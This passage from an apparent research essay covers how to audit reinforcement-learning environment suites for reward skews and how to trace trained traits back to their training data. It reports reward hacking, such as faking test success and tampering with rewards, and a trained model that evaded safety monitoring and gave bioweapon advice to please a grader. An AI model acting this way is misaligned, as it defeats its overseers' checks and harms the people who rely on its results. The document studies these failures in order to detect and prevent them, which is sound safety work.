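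Editing becomes unrealistic when a behavior affects the rest of the episode. An auditor can't measure the value of persistence by adding 20 steps to the transcript of a coding task, because those steps would have changed the files and the test results. The auditor would have to restart two copies of the environment from the middle of the episode and let one continue while the other stops. Other edits produce text that the policy would almost never write. The reward function's response to such text is real but has little effect on training, because training reinforces only what the policy produces.

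Using both methods helps the developer decide what to fix. If the observed and edited slopes are both positive, the developer should look at the grader or rubric. If only the observed slope is positive, as with the hints, the grader may be working properly and the mix of environments needs to change. If only the edited slope is positive, the better attempts may just happen to lack the behavior, and training could begin to reinforce it once the policy improves.

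### Matching the right things

Comparisons between groups of environments need similar care. Rajan asked whether models pass hackable tasks more often than others, which they might do if weak tests accept wrong answers. Rajan used 134 sets of results that developers had submitted to a public leaderboard, covering 49 tasks. Models passed the 28 hackable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks that people had rated equally difficult.

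The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 models. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the models attempted the same 49 tasks and an accident in the choice of tasks would affect all of them. Rajan therefore drew 2,000 random sets of tasks and calculated the gap for each. When the random sets had the same mix of difficulty ratings as the hackable tasks, at most one of them produced a gap as large as the real one. Also matching on the size of the correct fix did not change this result.

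Another explanation was that the hackable group excludes tasks that are nearly impossible to pass, since a task can count as hackable only if the attacking model passes its tests. The attacker had passed 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones, and models passed those 32 tasks 27.1 points more often than the rest. When Rajan also matched the random sets on whether the attacker could pass the task, the p-value rose to 0.09. Rajan then combined three runs of the attacker and counted 29 tasks as hackable in at least two of them. Models passed these 30.9 points more often, with a p-value of 0.014 under the same kind of matching.

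Hackability therefore seems to have a real but modest association with passing, and most of the original gap reflects which tasks are passable at all. Even the stricter comparison is open to dispute, because weak tests can make a task passable, so matching on passability may remove part of the effect that Rajan wanted to measure. The comparison is also limited by its small sample. Of the 39 tasks that the attacker passed in any run, 35 were hackable in at least one, which left only four that never were.

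In an audit of slopes, the auditor should match the suites on properties that don't depend on the suspected skew, such as task type and available tools. Matching on the number of rubric lines that mention uncertainty would hide the difference the auditor is looking for.

### A comparison for the example suite

Suppose an auditor compares the example suite with 10,000 environments that another model wrote from 50 templates of its own. Both suites have the same mix of coding and writing tasks. The auditor draws 2,000 environments from each suite and has a reference policy make eight attempts at each environment, four with a needless caveat and four without.

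If the rewards for similar attempts have a standard deviation of 0.10, each environment's estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.07. The true slopes also vary between environments, with the usual standard deviation of 0.10. The estimates therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.12.

Suppose the average slope is 0.011 in the example suite and 0.001 in the comparison suite. The difference of 0.010 has a standard error of 0.0039, and about 1% of random shuffles would produce a difference at least that large in either direction. This is good evidence that the example suite rewards needless caveats more than the comparison suite does.

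The difference is not good evidence about the two generators. If a fifth of the variance in the true slopes is between templates, shuffling whole templates would produce a difference that large about 30% of the time.

Next, the auditor can look for the cause of the gap. Suppose 20% of the example suite's rubrics contain the line about "acknowledging limitations," and the line gives 0.05 for a needless caveat. The auditor chooses 400 environments at random, removes the line wherever it appears, and scores the same attempts again. If the grader is otherwise consistent, the average slope will fall by about 0.010, with a standard error of 0.001. Because each environment is compared with itself, 400 environments give a more precise estimate than 4,000 did in the comparison between suites. A drop of that size would suggest that this line explains most or all of the gap.

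### Is any suite neutral?

Every comparison suite creates incentives of its own, so if two suites differ by 0.010, the comparison alone can't show which one is flawed. A suite written by people could reward answers with too few caveats, and a developer who adjusted the new suite to match it would copy the mistake.

The objection is correct, but an audit can be useful without a neutral suite. A developer choosing between two suites needs to know how they differ, and can then decide which incentive is preferable. Järviniemi and colleagues make a similar case for studying changes in behavior instead of absolute rates. If a model rarely interferes with its own shutdown, the cause might be a weak tendency toward self-preservation, or a general tendency to avoid interfering with anything people have set up. Varying whether interference would succeed helps separate these explanations.

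An auditor can narrow down the source of a skew by using several comparison suites with different origins. If the example suite favors caveats more than a suite written by people does, but not more than one from another model, the cause may be something that language models or their pipelines share. The auditor should choose the comparison suites before seeing any results, since someone who tried enough suites could probably find one that made the example suite look normal.

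An auditor can find a skew common to every available suite only by comparing the slopes with a written statement of what the developer wants. The statement doesn't need to give a single number for the whole suite. For persistence, a developer could specify that trying again should earn more when a fault is temporary, and that asking for help should earn more once only a person can fix the problem. Chen and colleagues built tasks of both kinds. When they gave agents a tool for asking a person for help, the share of attempts that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. An auditor could therefore check whether the suite contains any environments that reward stopping to ask for help.

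## How can an audit find a skew nobody thought to look for?

An auditor has to name a behavior before measuring its reward slope, so an audit of slopes can find only the skews that somebody thought to look for. OpenAI, for example, examined how mentions of goblins affected its rewards only after people had noticed them. To catch such a habit earlier, an auditor can test whether two suites differ in any way, or have a model suggest behaviors and measure a slope for each one.

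### Tests that need no named feature

A two-sample test assesses whether two collections could have come from the same source. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, base theirs on a statistic they call the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To apply it to environments, the auditor first has a model convert the text of each one into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. A function k, the kernel, then gives the similarity of any two embeddings, for example 1 for identical ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For suites X and Y,

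MMD² = (average k within X) + (average k within Y) − 2 × (average k between X and Y).

If one source produced both suites, an environment in X will be about as similar to those in Y as to the others in X, and the result will be near zero. If the averages are 0.42 within X, 0.40 within Y and 0.38 between them, the result is 0.06. The auditor can shuffle the suite labels, as in the permutation test for slopes, to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

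The name comes from an equivalent definition. Suppose a smooth function of limited size assigns a number to every environment. The MMD is the largest gap between the two suites' averages that any such function can produce, and the function that produces it is the witness function. Its value for an environment is proportional to the environment's average similarity to X minus its average similarity to Y, so the auditor can read the environments with the most extreme values to see where the suites differ most.

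With a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical, but no kernel can recover information missing from the embeddings.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, avoid choosing a kernel by training a classifier. The auditor takes equal numbers of environments from both suites, labels each with its suite, shuffles them, and divides them into a training part and a test part. The classifier learns from the training part to guess which suite an environment came from, then guesses for the test part. The statistic is its accuracy there:

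t = (number of correct guesses) / n,

where n is the size of the test part. If the suites don't differ, t will be close to 0.5, with a standard error of 1 / (2√n). With 2,000 test environments, an accuracy above about 51.8% is significant at the 5% level, and the test has about 85% power if the classifier's true accuracy is 53%. A simple classifier was about that accurate at recognizing a biased teacher's numbers in the subliminal learning experiments, so with enough data this test could detect a signal that no reader would see.

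Lopez-Paz and Oquab also compared the two approaches on machine-learning conference papers. With 216 papers in the test set, the classifier distinguished Bayesian papers from deep-learning papers in every trial. The full MMD test did so in 91% of trials, and a faster approximation in 26%.

### Differences that don't matter

Either test will almost always find a difference between suites written by different models. One model may use certain character names more often, or write longer instructions. Neither statistic accounts for reward, so a classifier could reach 99% accuracy from file names alone even if training on either suite would produce the same policy.

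A harmful difference can also be very hard for these tests to detect. Suppose a second suite is identical to the example suite except that its slopes for needless caveats average zero instead of 0.01. If the slopes follow a bell curve with the usual standard deviation of 0.10, even a classifier given each environment's exact slope could identify its suite correctly only 52% of the time. An auditor who ranked differences by classifier accuracy would put the file names far above the caveats.

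A result that is not significant doesn't show that the suites are the same, since the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. The auditor needs a test of equivalence for that claim, the subject of *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026). The auditor starts by assuming that the suites differ by at least a stated amount, then checks whether the data rule that out.

The auditor can account for reward by comparing attempts instead of environments. The auditor would train the classifier to predict which of two attempts in the same environment earned more reward. Much of what it learned would be about correctness, however, and the auditor would still need a description of whatever else it learned.

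### Descriptions from a language model

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two sets and had it complete a sentence about how the second set differed. Repeating this with other samples produced 60 candidate descriptions. A second model then compared 400 random pairs, with one text from each set, and judged which text fit each description better. The best descriptions were those for which it chose the second set's text most often.

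The researchers tried this on 54 datasets that people had already described. Without a second model to check its suggestions, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 came close to the human description for only 4 of them. Adding that check raised the number to 17, training the first model for the task raised it to 33, and using a larger GPT-3 raised it to 41. The method also revealed that a popular dataset for detecting subjective writing really contrasted movie reviews with plot summaries, which many researchers who used the dataset had missed.

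In the example suite, a model would learn much more from reading rubrics than from reading scored attempts. Of the rubrics, 20% give credit for "acknowledging limitations," so a model that reads five has a 67% chance of seeing at least one with that line. But if two attempts are otherwise similar and one has a needless caveat, the one with the caveat earns more only about 52% of the time, because other variation in the rewards is much larger than the caveat's effect. No model could detect this from ten attempts, although it might still suggest caveats as a plausible guess.

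### Comparing features and clusters

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, few of which are active on any one word. Many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as dogs or an apologetic tone. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,500 labeled features each text activated. They then subtracted each feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in another and had a judge model check the largest differences. In one comparison, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than other frontier models. Using a language model alone to generate hypotheses about the differences cost two to eight times as much.

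An audit can use the same features to find unexpected combinations, like the link between security jargon and refusal in the earlier example. Jiang and colleagues hid 10 texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method found the combinations, while a language model found them for some orderings of the texts but not others. They also found that math prompts in a special format appeared with the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the training data for Tulu-3, an openly documented model, and that the trained model had learned this pattern.

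Their setup could process only texts under 2,048 tokens, and many agents' episodes are far longer. The labeled set also seems to lack many features for harmful content, which an auditor might particularly want. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such features to training episodes from the negotiation game Diplomacy and adds language-model summaries, which reveal changes in strategy that are hard to see in the features.

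Clustering is another way to handle long transcripts. Rosu and Wang trained models to investigate other models for hidden behaviors, then used contrastive clustering to study 81,000 evaluation transcripts (*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Anthropic, 2026). A small model summarized the strategy in each transcript in one paragraph, and a program grouped similar summaries. A model then named each group by what set it apart from the others, and the researchers combined the groups into 14 types of strategy.

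The types of attempt differed clearly with the reward used in training. Two early reward schemes could be exploited. Policies trained on one became aggressive and manipulative, and those trained on the other pressed their targets for confessions or failed outright. The best policy mostly ran controlled experiments. These clusters show the effects of rewards after training, but an auditor could cluster a reference policy's attempts before training and check whether some types earn more reward than others in the same environment.

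Clusters of raw transcripts often reflect the task instead of the behavior. *Hodoscope* (2026) deals with this by first summarizing the purpose of each action, so that two agents searching for a function in different programs fall in the same cluster. *Taxi* (2026) clusters individual steps and can assign them to clusters by embeddings or text patterns without calling a model, so sorting very large collections would take less compute.

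### A search for biases in a reward model

The closest published search for unknown incentives is *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, in which Wang and colleagues examined Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led a major benchmark at the time. The researchers defined a bias as a feature that the reward model favors and a capable judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not. For a feature A,

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A),

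where the two answers in each pair are otherwise as similar as a rewriting model can make them. J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with A, counting ties as half. A is a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5.

The search covered 20 topics. Six open models answered prompts on each topic, and a language model looked for features that were more common in the answers with higher rewards. The researchers did not tell it that they wanted biases, and they reversed the scores it received, so its task was to find what made answers bad. A program measured R and J for each suggested feature, kept the most promising ones, and prompted the model for variations. After five rounds, the search had tested 320 features per topic.

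The remaining candidates then went through a stricter test on new prompts, with rewriting models from three companies. After a manual check, 17 candidates from 7 of the topics were left. On a third set of prompts, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of those 10 and one of the seven that failed. Reward changes are on the reward model's own scale, and ranges cover the three rewriting models.

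| Feature | Topic | Change in reward | Judge preferred it | Share of original answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% | 0.0% |
| Unsourced quotation from an official | Invented events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% | 1.6% |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% | 10.2% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% | 6.0% |
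| Praise for vigilance as responsible skepticism | Conspiracy theories | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36% | 33.1% |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" (failed) | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% | 0.0% |

The triple spaces show why repeated rounds can help. A typo in one sampled answer led to the suggestion that typos raise the reward. Typos turned out to lower the reward, and so did the next variation, repeated words. The variation after that, extra spacing, raised it. The quotations led the researchers to test invented details more generally, and these raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Searches with more rounds seemed to work better than one large round, but the researchers ran each version only once.

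They also planted known biases to see whether the first step would suggest them. It often suggested them even when the signal was very weak, which implies that the model was partly guessing from what the answers contained. It did best when some answers had the feature and others did not.

Other reward models have similar faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models. *UNMASK* (2026) recovered biases toward length, formatting and refusal language from a set of preference data without anyone specifying them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used just 50 pairs of answers to identify six likely biases in another reward model, including one for quantified uncertainty, which is similar to the needless caveat. Further training against the biases RewardExplainer found made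 three reward models less susceptible to them.

### From reward models to environments

The method should transfer best to environments where a grading model scores prose, because testing an edit to a coding agent's actions requires rerunning the episode. A suite also has thousands of rubrics and scripts instead of one scorer. The preference for triple spaces appeared in many conversational topics but not all, so an auditor would have to average each feature's effect over a random sample of environments.

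The definition of a bias also needs to change. "Hope this helps!" reliably raised the reward, but it didn't count as a bias because the judge had no preference. That test makes sense for finding bad answers, but it would miss an aggregate skew made up of habits that are harmless in any one answer, such as mentioning goblins. An auditor should ignore the judge's preference and compare the average slope with the developer's intention or with a comparison suite.

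Wang and colleagues caution that a trained policy may never learn some of these biases, because it may never produce the text that the reward model favors. Four of the ten confirmed biases appeared in fewer than 2% of the original answers. The praise for vigilance appeared in a third of them, so training could begin to reinforce it immediately. An auditor can estimate this risk by checking how often each feature appears in the starting policy's outputs. Rare features still deserve some attention, because those outputs change during training.

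### False discoveries

An auditor who tests 500 features at the 5% level should expect about 25 false alarms if none of them is truly skewed. If 20 are skewed and the test has 80% power, it will flag about 16 of those and about 24 of the other 480, so most of the flagged features will be false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of 0.0001. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real skews. Wang and colleagues accepted missing them because they cared more about avoiding false positives. An auditor who can follow up each finding, for instance by editing the suspected rubrics, may prefer to tolerate a few false positives.

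Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, provide a way to do that. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the findings, counted as zero when there are no findings. To keep it at or below a chosen level q with m tests, the auditor follows three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most (i / m) × q.
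3. Accept the features with the i smallest p-values as findings.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate this with 15 comparisons from a trial of heart-attack treatments. Nine had p-values below 0.05, but only three passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095 for a reduction in deaths, passed their procedure with q at 0.05 because it was below (4/15) × 0.05, or 0.013. None of the larger p-values passed. With 500 features, a single finding would still need a p-value of 0.0001 or less, but if 20 features had p-values of 0.002 or less, all 20 would pass.

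The guarantee is an average over many audits, so any one list may contain a larger share of false alarms. The original proof assumes independent tests, but caveats, hedging and answer length tend to occur together. Benjamini and Yekutieli later proved that the guarantee still holds under some forms of positive dependence. For any other kind of dependence, they gave a stricter version of the procedure, which divides q by about 6.8 when there are 500 tests.

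Many discovery tools lack this safeguard. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) compares earlier approaches, which return hypotheses based on raw frequencies or an agent's judgment. The paper's own discovery agent can call standard statistical tests.

### Testing on the other half

Even a careful correction fails if the auditor finds a feature and tests it on the same environments. Suppose the auditor compares 61,500 features in 1,000 environments from each of two suites that don't differ. If the features were independent, the largest difference would typically be more than four standard errors from zero. For a feature present in half of the environments, four standard errors is about nine percentage points. That gap would come entirely from picking the largest of many random differences, and the expected gap in new environments would be zero.

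The auditor should therefore search one half of the suite and test the resulting features on the other. If the search produces 20 candidates, the correction on the second half covers only 20 tests instead of 61,500. Splitting is even more important when a language model suggests the features, because nobody can count the possibilities it considered and rejected. The auditor must finalize the wording of each candidate before looking at the second half, and count every candidate tested there, including those that fail. Testing fewer candidates also reduces the sample needed to detect a skew of a given size.

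*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) follows this design to compare two models' responses. It uses one set of prompts only to generate hypotheses. A scorer that isn't shown which model wrote each response then tests the hypotheses on other prompts, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at 5%. All responses to a prompt stay in the same set, because near-copies in both sets could make a chance pattern look confirmed. For the same reason, an auditor making a claim about a generator should keep all environments from a template in the same half. With only 50 templates, each half would have 25, and a search could easily find features that are common in one half by chance.

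When an agent proposes features one at a time, the auditor can't sort all the p-values because later ones don't exist yet. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) handles this with a procedure called LORD, which sets a threshold for each test from the results so far. In a demonstration, it accepted all three real effects and neither of the two false ones. The threshold rose from 0.00074 for the fourth test to 0.00197 for the fifth because the fourth had produced a finding. The threshold shrinks after a long run of failures, so an agent that proposes hundreds of poor candidates makes it harder to confirm a good one later.

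## Which environments gave the trained model its traits?

A developer can measure reward slopes before training, but must test the trained policy to learn which traits it acquired. Group attribution can then help the developer decide which environments to repair. It estimates how much each group of environments, such as all those from one template or one team, contributed to a trait. The most direct method is to train again with a different mix of groups.

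### Training on one group, or on everything else

Suppose a policy adds needless caveats to 10% of its summaries before training on the example suite and to 20% afterward. The developer suspects the 2,000 environments whose rubrics give credit for "acknowledging limitations." Training the starting policy on those 2,000 alone would show whether they can produce the trait. Training it on the other 8,000 would show how much the suspected group contributed to the increase seen with the full suite. If the rate then ends at 12%, the group accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points. The results of the two experiments can differ greatly, because other environments may counteract the group's effect or duplicate it.

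In its August 2026 experiment with 80 hackable environments, Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on one group alone. The trained model attacked simulated systems and tampered with its reward function. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Another model simulated the results of every tool call, so none of the attacks reached a real system.

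In the same cybersecurity simulations, the starting checkpoint made no unauthorized attacks, and several public Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree. The trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode. This pattern fits what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

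Comparing the trained model with its starting checkpoint can't separate the effect of hackable rewards from the effect of more reinforcement learning on 80 demanding tasks. A better control would be a model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same environments. The experiment also doesn't show how much hackable environments contributed to the traits of any production model, since those models trained on many other environments as well.

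### Conflicting results on reward hacking

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reported a broader effect. They told a Claude model about certain reward hacks, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt, and trained it on Anthropic's production coding environments. Once the model learned to hack, it also behaved badly in unrelated tests, including tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious people.

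Two teams tried to reproduce this in 2026 with open models. In March, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems that they had made vulnerable to three hacks, one of which ends the program with a success code before any test runs. All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but only the Olmo models did when the information came from documents alone.

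The team also ran the same training with the hacks disabled, which gave them a control that a before-and-after comparison lacks. Olmo 32B became clearly more misaligned than its control. The increase in Olmo 7B was less certain, because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. Averaged across the tests, the document-trained models that hacked were misaligned in 6% to 13% of cases. Most of this misalignment came from a single test, Frame Colleague, on which one model scored 65%.

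*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, published by Yudelson and Ivanov in June, found almost no misalignment beyond the hacking itself. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of hackable coding environments without telling the models that any hacks existed. Both models discovered hacks and used them in new environments too. GPT-OSS replaced the computer's command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. But both models' misalignment scores were close to zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the test for interfering with a monitor, as it had before training.

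Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement:

- **The models.** Kimi and GPT-OSS both become broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples, so they are not immune. They may still respond differently to reinforcement learning.
- **What they knew beforehand.** Documents about hacking might teach a model to see it as one trait with bad associations. But MacDiarmid and colleagues and Golechha and colleagues both found some misalignment using prompts without documents.
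- **The variety of hacks.** Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model can memorize three hacks without changing in any general way, so more variety would cause more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov considered the opposite possibility, that varied hacks teach a set of separate tricks. They doubt this explains their result, because Anthropic's environments were probably at least as varied as theirs.
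- **The tests.** Golechha and colleagues replaced the original judges after finding that they sometimes mistook confused or garbled answers for misalignment.

The August experiment and Yudelson and Ivanov's result conflict less than they seem to. In both, hacking spread to other tasks with a visible or guessable score, and neither team found a general change in the model's character. Tests without a grader would have missed most of what Anthropic saw. This does not explain MacDiarmid and colleagues' broader result.

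Chance is another possible explanation, since two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different policies. Golechha and colleagues report three such pairs, which give a standard deviation between seeds of about 2 percentage points for the average over all tests, but 16 points for Frame Colleague. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post also reports that several private attempts to produce this kind of misalignment failed and were never published.

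### Testing eight groups in sixteen runs

If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, comparing one run with a group of environments to one run without it can reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more. A factorial design uses runs much more efficiently because each run helps test several groups at once.

Suppose the developer divides the suite into eight groups and can afford 16 training runs. Each group is present in eight runs and absent from the other eight. Its estimated effect is

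effect = (average trait rate in the 8 runs with the group) − (average trait rate in the 8 runs without it).

The plan must be balanced, so that each of the other groups is present in four of the eight runs on either side of this comparison. The other groups' effects then cancel out. The developer can construct such a plan as follows:

1. Use each of the 16 possible combinations of groups 1 to 4 once.
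2. Add group 5 to a run if it contains an odd number of groups 2, 3 and 4.
3. Apply the same rule to group 6 using groups 1, 3 and 4, to group 7 using groups 1, 2 and 3, and to group 8 using groups 1, 2 and 4.

One run will contain all eight groups, one will contain none, and the other 14 will contain four each. Every run should also include a fixed core of other environments, repeated as needed to make all the runs equally long. Otherwise, the effect of adding a group would include the effect of training for longer.

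With a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, the standard error of each effect is

√(3²/8 + 3²/8) = 1.5 points.

A test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect an effect of about 4.2 points, which is 2.8 times the standard error. This assumes the developer knows how much results vary between seeds. If the developer has to estimate this variation from the same 16 runs, the detectable effect is closer to 5 points.

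Leaving out one group at a time is much less efficient. With eight runs on the full suite and one run without each group, each group's estimated effect would have a standard error of 3.2 points, and only effects of about 9 points or more would be detectable. Matching the factorial design's precision would take 72 runs.

Even the factorial design can detect only large effects on a trait that varies widely between seeds. For a trait that varies as much as Frame Colleague did, the smallest detectable effect would be about 22 points. Sixteen full training runs of a leading model would also be extremely expensive. Developers can use a smaller model or shorter runs, but the results may not carry over. For example, the documents that led both Olmo models to hack had no such effect on either GPT-OSS model.

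### Groups that depend on one another

Two groups interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The table shows the rate of a trait after training on two groups, A and B, in two invented cases.

| Groups in training | Trait rate if A and B reinforce each other | Trait rate if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| A only | 7% | 15% |
| B only | 7% | 15% |
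| Both | 15% | 15% |

When the groups reinforce each other, adding A by itself raises the rate by 2 points, but removing A from the full suite lowers it by 8. A developer who tested each group alone would underestimate the problem. When either group produces the full effect by itself, removing only one of them changes nothing, so a developer might wrongly conclude that neither contributes. The factorial estimate averages a group's effect with and without the other group, which gives 5 points for A and 5 for B in both cases.

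The developer can estimate the interaction by subtracting A's effect without B from its effect with B. The difference is 6 points when the groups reinforce each other and −10 when either group alone is enough. In the 16-run design, the standard error of this difference is 3 points, twice that of a single group's effect, so an interaction must be about 8.4 points to be detected with 80% power. Eight groups form 28 pairs, and the design can estimate their interactions only in seven bundles of four. If one bundle looks large, the developer needs more runs to find out which pair is responsible.

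The effect of hackable environments probably depends on the safety training that accompanies them. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that varied safety training could prevent the broader misalignment, and Anthropic found evidence in August that alignment training environments can substantially reduce reward hacking. An experiment that trains only on hackable environments may therefore overstate their effect in a suite that also contains good safety environments.

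### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions use a trained model's gradients to predict how a small change in the training data would change its behavior. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, write the influence of a training example z on a behavior φ as

influence(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z).

Here θ is the model's parameters, and ℓ is its loss on the example, which training is meant to reduce. The gradient, ∇, describes how a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained model. The formula uses the inverse of H because a new example can move the parameters further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

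Suppose a model has only one parameter. Raising it by one unit raises the trait by 1 and lowers the example's loss by 0.2, and the curvature is 4. The influence is then −1 × (1/4) × (−0.2) = 0.05, so giving the example one more unit of weight in training would raise the trait by about 0.05.

A language model has billions of parameters, so its exact Hessian is too large to compute. Paulo and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, and a simpler method that measures only how closely the two gradients align. Another common method, TracIn, multiplies the gradients at each training step that used the example and adds up the results. *Concept Influence* (2026) attributes a general trait, such as sycophancy, to training data by using a direction in the model's internal activity instead of particular outputs.

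The simplest estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) similarly writes the total change in a training objective as a sum over examples. Adding up many scores reduces their relative error if the errors are independent, but errors shared by all members accumulate. A sum also ignores interactions, so it could miss the case where either of two groups is enough to produce a trait.

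Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, learn effects from many retrained models instead of gradients. Applied to groups, a datamodel is the regression

trait rate ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ,

where x is 1 if a run included the group and 0 if it didn't, and each w is that group's estimated effect. The 16-run factorial design is a small datamodel with carefully chosen combinations. Estimating a separate effect for each of 10,000 environments would require far more runs, so grouping is what makes the method affordable.

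The best way to test influence scores is to retrain the model without selected examples and see whether its behavior changes as the scores predict. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of their answers to general questions misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. The rate for each condition is an average over 12 training runs, so seed variation is unlikely to explain the differences. The scores worked less well on models other than the one used to compute them.

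### When the policy generates its own data

Those experiments used supervised training, where removing one example leaves the others unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the episodes it trains on. If a developer removes the environments that reward needless caveats, the policy will also write fewer caveats in the remaining environments, so training there will have fewer caveats to reward or penalize. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *A Snapshot of Influence* by estimating influence only within one round of training, during which the episodes stay fixed.

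An episode's effect in one round can be a poor predictor of its effect on the final policy. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found episode steps in a simulated moon-landing task that seemed harmful at first but improved the policy in the long run. Their method estimates how a change in the data affects both the parameter updates in later rounds and the episodes that the policy produces in those rounds.

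Liu and colleagues then removed subsets of the data, retrained, and compared the results with the summed influence scores. They measured the agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order.

| Method | Simulated ant | Simulated cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, later updates only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
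| RL-IF, later updates and new episodes | 0.19 | 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.2 is weak. A developer who used such scores to guess which of two subsets had the larger effect would be right only about 57% of the time. The experiment also covered just two rounds of training. Accounting for new episodes made almost no difference, but Liu and colleagues caution that it could matter more in other settings.

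Weak scores can still be useful for filtering. By removing the episode steps scored as most harmful, the same researchers reduced the data needed to reach a given performance by an average of 42.8% over six simulated tasks. Filtering this way helps a developer even if many individual choices are wrong, but attributing a trait to a particular group requires more accuracy.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a language model with a trait whose cause was known. A small Qwen model first learned from ten examples to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT." Then, early in GRPO training, some attempts earned a large bonus for containing QZXBT. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the bonus attempts reduced the trait by 15 to 35 points, while removing the same number of other attempts had no effect.

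Between 38% and 42% of the attribution methods' top choices were responsible attempts, compared with about 9% of random choices, but ranking attempts by gradient size alone, with no information about the trait, did about as well. GRPO makes no update unless rewards differ, and the bonus created those differences, so large gradients showed when the policy was learning something but not what it was learning. Among the steps that did produce updates, no method did much better than chance.

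Nautiyal also scored individual attempts, adjusting for the probability the model assigned to each text. In one run, the method ranked an attempt with the trait above one without it 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a fresh set of attempts from the same checkpoint, the figure was 53%, which chance could explain. The trait's strength also ranged from 40% to 100% across three runs with identical settings.

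Adding up such scores by group may not help. In a group of moderately difficult environments, attempts often earn different rewards, so the gradients are large and the group could look influential for almost any trait. Before trusting a group's score for caveats, the developer could calculate scores for several unrelated traits and check that the same group doesn't rank highest for all of them.

### Concentrated and diffuse causes

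Attribution has worked better in other kinds of language-model post-training, at least when a limited part of the data is responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied an Olmo model that, after preference training with DPO, began complying with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

The researchers compared the model's internal activity for the new, compliant answers with its activity for the earlier refusals. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched this change. Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. The ranking cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge.

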